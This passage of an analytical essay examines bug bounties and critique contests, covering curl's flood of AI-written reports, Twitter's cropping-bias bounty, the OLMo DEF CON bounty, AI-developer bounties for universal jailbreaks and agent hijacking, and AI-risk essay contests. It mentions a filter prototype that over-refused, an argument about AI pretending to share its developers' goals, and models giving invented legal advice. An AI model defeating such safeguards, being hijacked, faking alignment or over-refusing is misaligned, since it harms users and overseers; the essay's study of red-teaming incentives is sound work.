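Duplicate reports also waste researchers' time. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, but others can keep finding it until the sponsor fixes it. The median resolution time in Sridhar and Ng's data was 52 days. Mozilla has offered rewards for duplicates too, which lowers researchers' risk of working unpaid but means paying more than once for the same flaw.

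A sponsor can also use a bounty to buy silence. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and did not tell the public until a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief over the cover-up. An honest sponsor may also pay for a report and then leave the flaw in place. Payment therefore shows only that the sponsor accepted the report, and a patch and an advisory are needed to show that it acted on it.

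### Bugs fixed and security gained

Fixing a flaw protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi et al., 2023) argues that a report's value depends partly on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before the company's own staff found and patched it.

Suppose one flaw could cause $10 million of damage but has a one in 1,000 chance of being exploited before the staff fix it, so its expected cost is $10,000. A second flaw could cause only $500,000 of damage but has a one in five chance of being exploited, so its expected cost is $100,000. A rating based only on possible damage would place the first flaw far above the second, although fixing the second is worth ten times as much.

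Nobody can directly observe how likely a flaw is to be found, so Atefi and colleagues measure how hard it is to find by the probability that people will rediscover it. Duplicate reports are useful evidence because an attacker might also find a flaw that several researchers found independently. Atefi and colleagues recommend paying researchers more to look for the types of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit.

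Publishing a flaw also creates work, because security teams around the world check and update their systems each time curl gets a new entry in the CVE list. Stenberg thinks this work does more harm than good for the most far-fetched flaws. He complains that many AI-generated reports describe flaws that depend on combinations of settings nobody is likely to use, and he would rather fix those as ordinary bugs.

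Bounties also encourage researchers to look for individual flaws rather than their common causes. Stenberg estimates that 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities curl had confirmed in 2026 by November would probably not have occurred in a programming language that manages memory more safely. Someone who argued for changing the language would be making a broader criticism than any of those 14 reports, but would have no reproducer to send. Stenberg rejects changing the language because he thinks a rewrite would introduce new problems and gradual improvement works better.

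### Why curl stopped paying

curl started its bounty programme in April 2019. By the time it ended, researchers had reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned over $100,000, or a little more than $1,150 for each. A separate project, the Internet Bug Bounty, had put up the money for many years. Stenberg considered the programme a success until people began sending in large numbers of plausible but false reports that they had written with AI.

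| Reports | Did curl offer rewards? | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | 15–16% |
| One AI scan in November 2026 | No | 11% |

If 15% of reports identify a real vulnerability, maintainers have to check about seven reports to find one. At 5%, they have to check 20. If each check takes two hours, the time needed to find one vulnerability rises from about 13 hours to 40, even if the bounty stays the same.

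Before curl ended its rewards on January 31, 2026, its maintainers tried several ways to reduce bad reports. According to LWN, they required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming reduced the number of bad reports but did not stop them. Stenberg also considered charging a small fee for each report, but decided against it because handling international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

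At first the number of reports dropped sharply. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time, and the move may have contributed to the drop. Curl returned to HackerOne in March without the rewards. The number of reports soon climbed to about twice the 2025 rate, yet the share of valid ones recovered. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly every report now showed signs of AI.

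Stenberg suspected that rewards had encouraged bad reports, but they can't fully explain the surge at curl. HackerOne's figures for the previous year showed no similar surge at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Ending the rewards doesn't fully explain the recovery either. In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers of dozens of other projects reported the same shift towards good AI-assisted reports, including at Firefox, which has long paid bounties. Better AI models probably account for much of the improvement, although losing the chance of a reward may have discouraged some of the worst reporters.

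### Valid flaws found with AI

AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl while its maintainers were complaining about false reports. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, says in the months before the bounty closed, its system found five flaws that received CVE numbers and also led to 24 other changes to the code.

In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's team accepted only one, with low severity. A security engineer working with OpenAI then spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues, one of which was a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026. Stenberg had concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Four months later Tong used Anthropic's scanner to find the most serious flaw in curl in almost three years.

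The same scanner produced the batch of reports in November. As Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), it listed 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the others were not bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the very flaw it warned about. So the scanner was right that something was wrong in 41 of the 45 cases, but it greatly overstated how much most of them mattered. (curl had also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% is not fully comparable with earlier rates.)

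curl confirmed almost as many vulnerabilities in less than 11 months of 2026 as it had in nearly seven years of paying for them. It offered rewards for only the first of those months. This doesn't show that rewards are useless, because AI companies have their own reasons to look for flaws in famous software. Finding them advertises the companies' products. A less well-known project may not get the same free attention.

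Handling the reports has become the bottleneck. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. In July the maintainers accepted reports only from customers with paid support contracts, so that they could rest. In October they began handling minor flaws in public, partly to share the work. That gives attackers a little more time to use a flaw before the fix is released, a risk Stenberg accepts for minor flaws.

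Much larger companies have had similar trouble. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how a valuable finding got lost among poor AI-generated reports at Apple. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google froze its bounty programme for open-source software in October 2026. Wang and colleagues had used that programme as one of their two comparisons.

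Some platforms now use AI for triage as well. HackenProof handles 70% of submissions without a human and hopes to reach 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). This should work best where a machine can run the code that reproduces the bug and check the result. Deciding whether a real flaw matters is harder to automate. A sponsor may also never learn about the good reports that its filter rejects.

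Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers to share the work. Funding developers is probably a better use of a sponsor's money than another bounty when AI tools can find flaws faster than maintainers can assess and fix them.

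## Bounties for harmful AI behaviour

A curl maintainer can check whether a reported flaw is real by running the reporter's test case. Someone who thinks an AI system treats people unfairly or gives dangerous answers can often demonstrate the behaviour just as clearly, but the sponsor may still disagree that it is harmful or think it too rare to matter. Some sponsors have dealt with this by publishing a scoring rubric or a pass mark in advance. This makes it possible to pay strangers for such reports, but it doesn't settle how much a harm matters or what the system would do outside the test. There is also little public evidence that these bounties have changed decisions. Twitter had already begun to remove the feature concerned when it ran the best-known one.

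### Twitter's cropping algorithm

From January 2018 Twitter used an algorithm to decide which part of a photo to show in a preview. It predicted how strongly each point would draw a viewer's eye and centred the crop on the highest-scoring one. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the algorithm favoured him over a Black colleague. Thousands of people saw the post, and many ran their own tests.

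Twitter's staff then investigated, and *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) found that the algorithm tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men. Because the algorithm centred each crop on the single highest-scoring point, it could magnify small differences, choosing a face that scored 0.51 over one that scored 0.49. The paper recommended dropping the algorithm, partly because fairness statistics could not capture some objections, such as that people had no say in how Twitter cropped their photos. In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard photos uncropped on mobile phones.

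Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited people to find harms that the company had missed, and supplied the code. It opened on July 30 and ran for a week. Despite its name, it was an open contest, with five fixed prizes totaling $7,000 (listed in HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*).

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The algorithm preferred slim, young, light-skinned faces |
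| Second | $1,000 | It almost never picked people with white hair out of a group |
| Third | $500 | It treated memes in English and Arabic script differently |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Adding padding around an image could prevent the crop |

Yee told Tech Brew (*Behind the scenes*, 2021) that Twitter needed a rubric because people disagree about what is harmful or fair. The rubric gave points for each type of harm and adjusted them for factors such as the number of people affected.

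A self-assessment published by one entrant, Anita Lilla Verő of Cambridge University, shows how this worked. *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive* paired photos from richer and poorer homes and found that the algorithm favoured the poorer homes' rooms but the richer homes' possessions. Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 20 for under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for harm to reputation, a total of 63. Five factors between 1.0 and 1.5, for damage, affected users, likelihood, justification and clarity, added up to 6.3. Multiplying the two totals gave a score of 396.9.

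Under this scoring method, the names people give to a harm can change the score more than the number of people it affects. Even if nobody disputed the experiment, the score would have fallen by 5% if Verő had set the factor for affected users at 1.0 instead of 1.3, and by 24% if a judge had decided that the erasure was the under-representation under another name and removed its 15 points.

Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, praised much of the rubric but objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. The worst harms often fall on small groups, such as trans people, and this rule gives researchers less reason to study those harms. The objection seems right in principle, though by Verő's figures the penalty would have been small.

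Twitter's team had less than 48 hours to grade about 32 entries before passing them to four judges, including Twitter's head of security. Some of the staff felt strongly about entries that had scored too low to win, so the team improvised a category of honourable mentions. The prize money was awarded according to the rubric, though even the people who had helped write it were not convinced that the ranking was right.

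A Twitter spokesperson said that the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product", according to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*. The spokesperson expected the entries to inform how the company thought about similar problems, which puts the entries at the second of the five steps, investigation. The people who complained in 2020, all unpaid, are much more likely to have changed the product. In Twitter's own account, which Predictive Analytics World reposted, their complaints came first, then the staff's study, then the changes of May 2021.

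### Testing a model against its own documentation

In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, ran a bounty on its language model OLMo at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part over two days. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The judges, who came from the institute and a partner organisation, asked whether a flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted OLMo's documentation. The institute had written ambitious documentation, claiming that OLMo suited all common uses, to give participants claims to contradict. Comparing a model's behaviour with a written promise is much easier than deciding whether the behaviour is harmful, but it lets a sponsor stop a behaviour from counting as a flaw by promising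 less.

Judging the evidence was harder than in a security bounty, because a language model may answer most requests of a given kind well and a few badly. A model that fails on average once in 50 attempts has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. One bad answer therefore shows that the model can fail, but not whether it fails 2% or 20% of the time. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the model behaved well.

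Most early reports nevertheless relied on single examples, and the judges sent them back. During the first day, the judges changed the rules to offer $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce examples of OLMo's safeguards failing, so that evening the judges stopped paying for those. This annoyed one security engineer, who still went on to gather more systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the total payout.

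The judges couldn't avoid questions of harm entirely. Whether OLMo should have refused a request sometimes depended on why the user was asking, and some material that is illegal or taboo in one country is acceptable in another. The judges also found that the organisers had connected OLMo to its separate safety filter more permissively than expected. Many reports partly reflected that choice, so they are weaker evidence of how OLMo would behave in a product that used the filter differently.

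The clearest recorded result came from a policy researcher who showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The institute changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to cite invented cases in court, as lawyers had already done with other models. They offer no data on whether users read such warnings, and OLMo would still have given the advice. Another of the institute's web pages already disclaimed this use, but participants had not seen it. The bounty therefore reached the third step, a revised text. The institute also expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and its filter, which would matter more.

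### Bounties for defeating a safeguard

AI developers have narrowed the question further by naming a safeguard and defining what counts as defeating it. They pay the highest rewards for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a safeguard consistently across many topics.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited selected researchers to attack an unreleased version of a filter that stops its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the bounty ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one covering its next model. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a broader programme, mostly concerned with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Its top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) also made its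 biology bounty a standing programme and doubled the main reward.

| Programme | What earns payment | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filter, May 2025 | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI's safety bounty, from March 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Open to the public |
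| OpenAI's biology bounty, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |

OpenAI pays for a report that an outsider can hijack someone's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule is easy to apply and is a reasonable way to exclude flukes, but it is a poor measure of harm. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet someone who tried it on 10,000 people would succeed against about 1,000. For other harmful actions by agents, OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm", which its staff must judge.

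Google had paid over $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. It does not pay for the most disputed cases, which are jailbreaks and alignment problems (roughly, a model acting against its developer's or users' intentions). Google still wants to hear about them, but does not consider a reward programme the right format for problems with what a model says. OpenAI's safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find online.

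A clear win in the biology bounty would show that someone can defeat the safeguard on OpenAI's chosen questions, but not how much the answers would help a person who wanted to make a weapon. If nobody wins, the safeguard may be strong, or too few skilled people may have tried. Either result would also soon be out of date, because OpenAI planned to stop testing GPT-5.5 less than three weeks after it announced the standing programme for GPT-5.6.

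This kind of bounty also rewards people only for finding harmful requests that a safeguard allows, not harmless ones that it refuses. A filter that blocked every question about biology would never require its sponsor to pay a reward, but it would be useless to biologists. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many requests. The people attacking it had no particular reason to report this. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38% and did about as well against artificial tests.

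None of the three announcements gives the number of valid findings or names a change that followed, which is unsurprising in an announcement. Details of a successful attack could help people misuse a model, but a company could publish the number of findings it accepted, or say that one had delayed a release, without revealing much. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's separate security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026. Without similar figures for safeguards, the bounties' effect on companies' decisions is unknown.

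Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic has also required participants in a bounty on its filter to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's timing in 2025 was still good, because a company can act on a finding most easily before it releases the safeguard.

### Reporting flaws that no bounty covers

Many people who find a flaw in an AI system are not taking part in a bounty. People who find a software security flaw can follow an established procedure for reporting it privately before they publish. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed an equivalent for AI, and the OLMo event was partly a trial of it. Shayne Longpre and others made a further proposal in 2025 for general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues turned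 that work into a reporting form after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts.

They describe several ways in which security practice falls short:

- Security procedures work best when a flaw is either present or absent, but an AI model may misbehave only some of the time.
- Most consumer models run on the developer's servers. Users often can't tell when the version changes, so they may be unable to reproduce a problem later.
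- The same flaw can affect several companies' models, yet there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.
- Many reporting channels accept only security vulnerabilities, although an AI system can do harm without an attacker, as it did to the lawyers who cited invented cases.

The reporting systems are part of the problem. Many AI researchers did not know which systems existed. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the name of the model but not for details that developers need, such as the version and whether the user accessed it through a website or another company's product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends giving people who test AI systems in good faith the legal protection that many security researchers already have.

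FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. Researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

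Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, people can report harms that the developer never thought to prohibit, but the developer can also reply that no such policy exists. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute. The Algorithmic Justice League says that better reporting will achieve little unless companies have staff and procedures for ranking reports of harm and acting on them.

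## Contests and bounties on AI risk arguments

People who attack an AI system's safeguards can show the system misbehaving. A critic who thinks that a funder expects AGI too soon has no such demonstration to offer, so the judges can only decide whether the argument persuades them. Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 for six essays of this kind in 2023, and the contest's organiser said afterwards that they had not changed the judges' views much. Two years later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, paid two critics $500 each and ended up changing one of its published forecasts by more than two years. The difference is largely that the project's critics had a model with public code to examine.

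### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Entrants in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. This made it hard to enter with an argument that nobody can usefully estimate such probabilities, or that Open Philanthropy's AI grants did harm whatever the probabilities were. The *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* also barred entries that disparaged the sponsor or injured its goodwill. This looks like standard legal wording, but it is an odd condition for a contest meant to find the sponsor's mistakes.

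The judges were Open Philanthropy's own employees and contractors. Schukraft and Favaloro kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs, but published the range of the judges' opinions before the contest. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for the chance of catastrophe.

The judges in Open Philanthropy's contest gave each essay two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much it changed their beliefs and one for how well it clarified concepts. The first score had about two-thirds of the weight, but an essay could make up for a low score there by clarifying concepts well. An essay that scored 2 for changing beliefs and 9 for clarifying concepts would get 4.3 overall, while one that scored 5 for changing beliefs and 2 for clarifying concepts would get 4.0. The rules required Open Philanthropy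 to pay the winners but not to use anything they had written.

David Thorstad, the reader who asked for a broader panel, pointed out that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally fill most of the panel with outside experts. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and acknowledged that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone who wrote in an unfamiliar style. But the contest was meant to change the staff's thinking, and Schukraft thought an outsider would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view. That is a fair answer if the aim is to learn what changes the staff's minds, but it doesn't help establish whether they ought to have changed. Another reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could commit in advance to acting on the judgement of a more diverse group, which would have given outsiders real power over its decisions.

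The contest partly replaced the much larger Future Fund competition, which ended when FTX collapsed. Schukraft and Favaloro hoped that people who had started writing for that competition would publish their work.

### Reading AI timelines from interest rates

One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to an essay about bond markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates would be much higher than they are. People have less reason to save if they expect to be vastly richer or dead in 20 years, so fewer want to lend and borrowers have to pay more.

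A standard economic formula makes this precise:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things now rather than later, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ is how much people want to even out their spending over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an AI-driven boom, implies 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government debt was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

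Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors are right and AGI is probably decades away, or investors are wrong and anyone who bets on rising interest rates could make a great deal of money. In the second case, they argued, philanthropists who expect AGI soon should borrow while rates are low.

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of the boom. The puzzle is much smaller for someone who thinks AGI is merely possible. Suppose a lender making a 20-year loan sees a 45% chance that AGI will make the repayment worthless to them, because they will be either dead or extremely rich. The repayment matters only in the other 55% of cases, so the lender will want it to be 1.8 times as large (1 ÷ 0.55), which adds about three percentage points to the yearly rate. If the chance is 10%, it adds only about half a point. The judges' estimates ranged from 10% to 45%, so the same bond prices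 were a much more serious challenge to the judge with the highest estimate than to the judge with the lowest.

A judge also had to decide whether bond prices would reflect such beliefs. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors who expect AGI soon can't get rich by betting on it, because the bet ties up their money until they are dead or no longer need it. They would do better to spend more now, but no single investor can spend enough to affect bond prices.

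The essay's historical evidence doesn't settle this. In data from four countries, faster growth seemed to follow higher real interest rates, but Chow and colleagues judged the relationship by eye and acknowledged that the data points were not independent. They found almost nothing on how interest rates respond to the threat of extinction, so they turned to studies of individuals. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This is good evidence that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but little evidence of whether bond traders have thought about AGI.

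Anyone can look up the interest rate and check the algebra, but the more a judge trusts the market, the more a low rate should reduce a 45% estimate.

### An argument about evolution

The other first prize went to an entry criticizing an analogy between human evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped humans very slowly, but human abilities grew explosively once people were learning and inventing for themselves. Some researchers expect AI training to produce a similar jump, called the "sharp left turn", in which something inside the system starts improving much faster than the training process was improving it.

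Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that human abilities leapt because culture let people pass on their knowledge, most of which would otherwise have died with them, as it does with other animals. In Pope's view, AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, so developers should not expect the same leap.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because the cause of a past event is rarely the same as anything in AI. In the discussion of that response, a defence of Pope repeated his essay's example of a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. The company's accident record would be terrible, but other carmakers would have nothing to learn from it.

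Both sides agree that an analogy is worthless if the causes have nothing in common, and both would presumably accept one if the causes were identical. They disagree about how similar the causes have to be, and no experiment can settle that question. Some of Pope's claims about biology are easier to check, and another critic disputed those too.

### What the prizes changed

Most of the six winning essays gave reasons to worry less about AI. One estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI will by default only pretend to share its developers' goals, and another argued that a system trained to imitate people is probably safe. Some readers took the prizes as a sign that Open Philanthropy now thought the danger less urgent.

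Schukraft told them that the winning entries had not collectively changed the judges' views much. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own views, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. Schukraft added that other employees might have chosen different winners. In the announcement, Schukraft had already written that a different panel could reasonably have picked others, and that readers should not treat the choice as a guide to the organisation's research tastes.

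Readers also asked which arguments the judges had found convincing, and whether any of their estimates had changed. The announcement does not give the judges' scores or their estimates after reading the entries, and it mentions no change to a grant. Open Philanthropy had already published half of a useful record when it gave the judges' starting ranges. It could have published each judge's estimates from before and after the contest without naming anyone. (Ranges alone could hide a lot, because a judge in the middle could change their mind completely without affecting either end.)

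The contest therefore reached the second of the five steps, investigation. Some judges may have revised an estimate slightly, but outsiders can't tell which estimate or in which direction. The contest's effect on grants is unknown.

A funder that spends heavily on AI risk should want to know the strongest case against doing so, even if that case doesn't change its staff's minds. If 135 submissions contain nothing decisive, that is some evidence that the funder's view is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on who entered, and Schukraft had expected most entrants to share Open Philanthropy's basic outlook already. It would also be worrying if people who had studied the subject for years changed their views dramatically after reading a few essays.

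Even a large change of mind might not have changed any funding, just as GiveWell's large correction to its estimates for bed nets changed no grants. But GiveWell's critics knew its bar for funding. Schukraft and Favaloro didn't give entrants a figure at which Open Philanthropy would spend less on AI, so entrants had no threshold to aim for.

It is also unclear how much new criticism the prizes prompted. The interest-rate essay appeared in January 2023, two months before the contest opened, although Open Philanthropy had already announced plans for it. The work that Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views came from a forecasting tournament outside the contest, and it gave the tournament's organisers a separate $75,000 prize.

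### Criticism that accepts the sponsor's assumptions

A broader complaint about such contests is that sponsors reward critics who share their basic assumptions. Mowshowitz made this complaint in 2022 about a contest for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and has close ties to Open Philanthropy. *Announcing a contest* offered about $100,000 in prizes for critical work, from fact-checks to philosophical objections, and people outside the movement could enter. According to the announcement, the money came from a Future Fund programme, and so ultimately from FTX.

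In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Mowshowitz praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all. But he thought they had made clear that they wanted a well-presented critique that left effective altruism's foundations alone and led to some concrete improvement they could point to. He entered the essay in the contest and won a minor prize. He later commented that the prize had in a sense proved his point, but that he didn't think the essay had changed anyone's mind.

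Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took nearly the opposite view. In an essay that Zabel (2022) reposted in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, Alexander compared a detailed critique of criminal justice grants with a sweeping complaint that reformers think too much about individuals and too little about social structures. He could not have guessed the conclusion of the detailed critique before reading it, but he could predict the sweeping one quite well. He wrote the essay partly because he expected someone to argue that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off the fundamental kind (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022).

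Alexander makes a good point, since a sponsor usually learns less from a text with a predictable conclusion. But a predictable objection can still be right, and a sponsor may have heard it many times without answering it. The two views are also compatible, because specific criticism may be the most useful kind for improving a programme without helping to show whether the programme should exist.

The judges partly accepted Mowshowitz's complaint. One, who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points but thought most critics repeated old ones, some dating back to 2011. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, the same judge listed Mowshowitz's essay among the best they disagreed with and praised its list of effective altruism's assumptions. Another judge agreed that important kinds of criticism were missing and liked the idea of a second panel of the movement's opponents. A reader who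 read the 31 prize-winning essays thought only four really criticised the movement.

FTX collapsed about two months after the deadline, and a reader of Mowshowitz's essay later complained that the contest had done nothing to stop it. That is a harsh standard, because outsiders couldn't see FTX's accounts, but a contest funded by FTX was probably a poor place to look for doubts about the company.

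The complaint applies only partly to the AI Worldviews Contest. Most of its winners argued against the conclusions of the sponsor, Open Philanthropy, rather than flattering it. But they challenged its estimates, and the contest's two questions gave them little opportunity to challenge its decision to base grants on such estimates.

### Bounties on the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario. In it, an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, and much more powerful systems soon follow. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply.

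AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also offers at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast, if they would then have written the scenario substantially differently. The team judges the criticisms itself, as Open Philanthropy's staff did, but critics don't compete for a fixed number of prizes.

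The scenario came with two models of when a superhuman coder might arrive. The simpler one extended a trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Length here means how long a task takes people. The model started at 15 minutes, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time, with an assumed doubling time of about 4.5 months. A version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before had 40–45% weight.

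Peter Johnson, a reader, noticed that this version barely depends on how capable AI is today. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total, so the model reaches tasks of unlimited length in less than four years from any starting point. Johnson tried starting with tasks of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original starting point. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reports that the full model's median date for a superhuman coder then moved only to 2035.

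AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an early reply to critics, admitted that the team had built this part of the model quickly and roughly. The team later argued in its response to titotal that anyone who lowers the starting point should also make the first doubling slower, because the AI's ability determines how hard the next doubling is. That seems right, but users of the published model had to work it out for themselves.

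The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, also found the symptom of a coding mistake. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that earlier AI systems had slowed research down, which makes no sense. The code interpolated wrongly between 1.1 and 8.5. For the speed-up halfway through, it took the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, which gave 3.06. It should have used the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5. The square root of 0.1 × 7.5 is about 0.87, so the speed-up should have been 1.87.

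AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing this moved the model's median date back by nine months. This fix, the other changes that titotal and Johnson prompted, and a few small changes of the team's own together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. These figures use the assumptions of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

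| Criticism | What the project did | Furthest step on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| The code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way | Fixed the mistake, which delayed the median by nine months | Three: revised an estimate |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Published a new version that also shows the model's own curves | Three: revised a text |
| The write-up did not make clear how much rested on intuition | Added a disclaimer and other clarifications | Three: revised a text |
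| The model gave too much weight to ever-faster doublings | Thought again and decided the weight should have been higher | Two: investigated |
| People should not base life decisions on a model this weak | Disagreed, because the alternative is intuition alone | One: acknowledged |

The record is good partly because the team revisited the question. In its first reply, in June 2025, the team doubted that titotal's criticisms would move its median significantly. It later edited the reply to say they plausibly would, and by the end of the year it had calculated the effect. A study of the contest based only on first replies would have missed most of this change.

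The dispute over ever-faster doublings was much harder to resolve. The team agreed to drop one argument after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion, and admitted that it had explained the rest badly. Its main remaining argument is that an AI better than people at everything could complete a task of any length. To get from 15 minutes to unlimited length in a finite time, AI must eventually improve faster than steady doubling allows. That follows if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun, or that each doubling takes 10% less time rather than 2%. Both sides agree that other curves also fit the past data.

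The project publishes forecasts and doesn't make grants, so the clearest decision it could have changed was what to say in the scenario. It added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and its median dates were somewhat later, but it still considered 2027 plausible. By August 2025, Kokotajlo's personal median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2029. When he announced that change, he mentioned a conversation with another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, so it can't simply be credited to titotal and Johnson.

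It is also unclear whether the bounty produced the criticism. titotal's critique was almost as long as the write-up it examined, included about a dozen original graphs and took up a lot of spare time. titotal reported writing it because the scenario kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. Advertising the bounty may have done more to commit the team to answering critics than to attract criticism.

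The correction may not have made the forecast more accurate, either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has been progressing about 70–90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. If that pace continued, the milestone set for March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028, which is closer to the model's original median of August 2027 than to the corrected one of November 2029. This is a rough calculation based on the project's own scoring, but it shows that fixing a real mistake can make a forecast worse if another mistake was cancelling it out.

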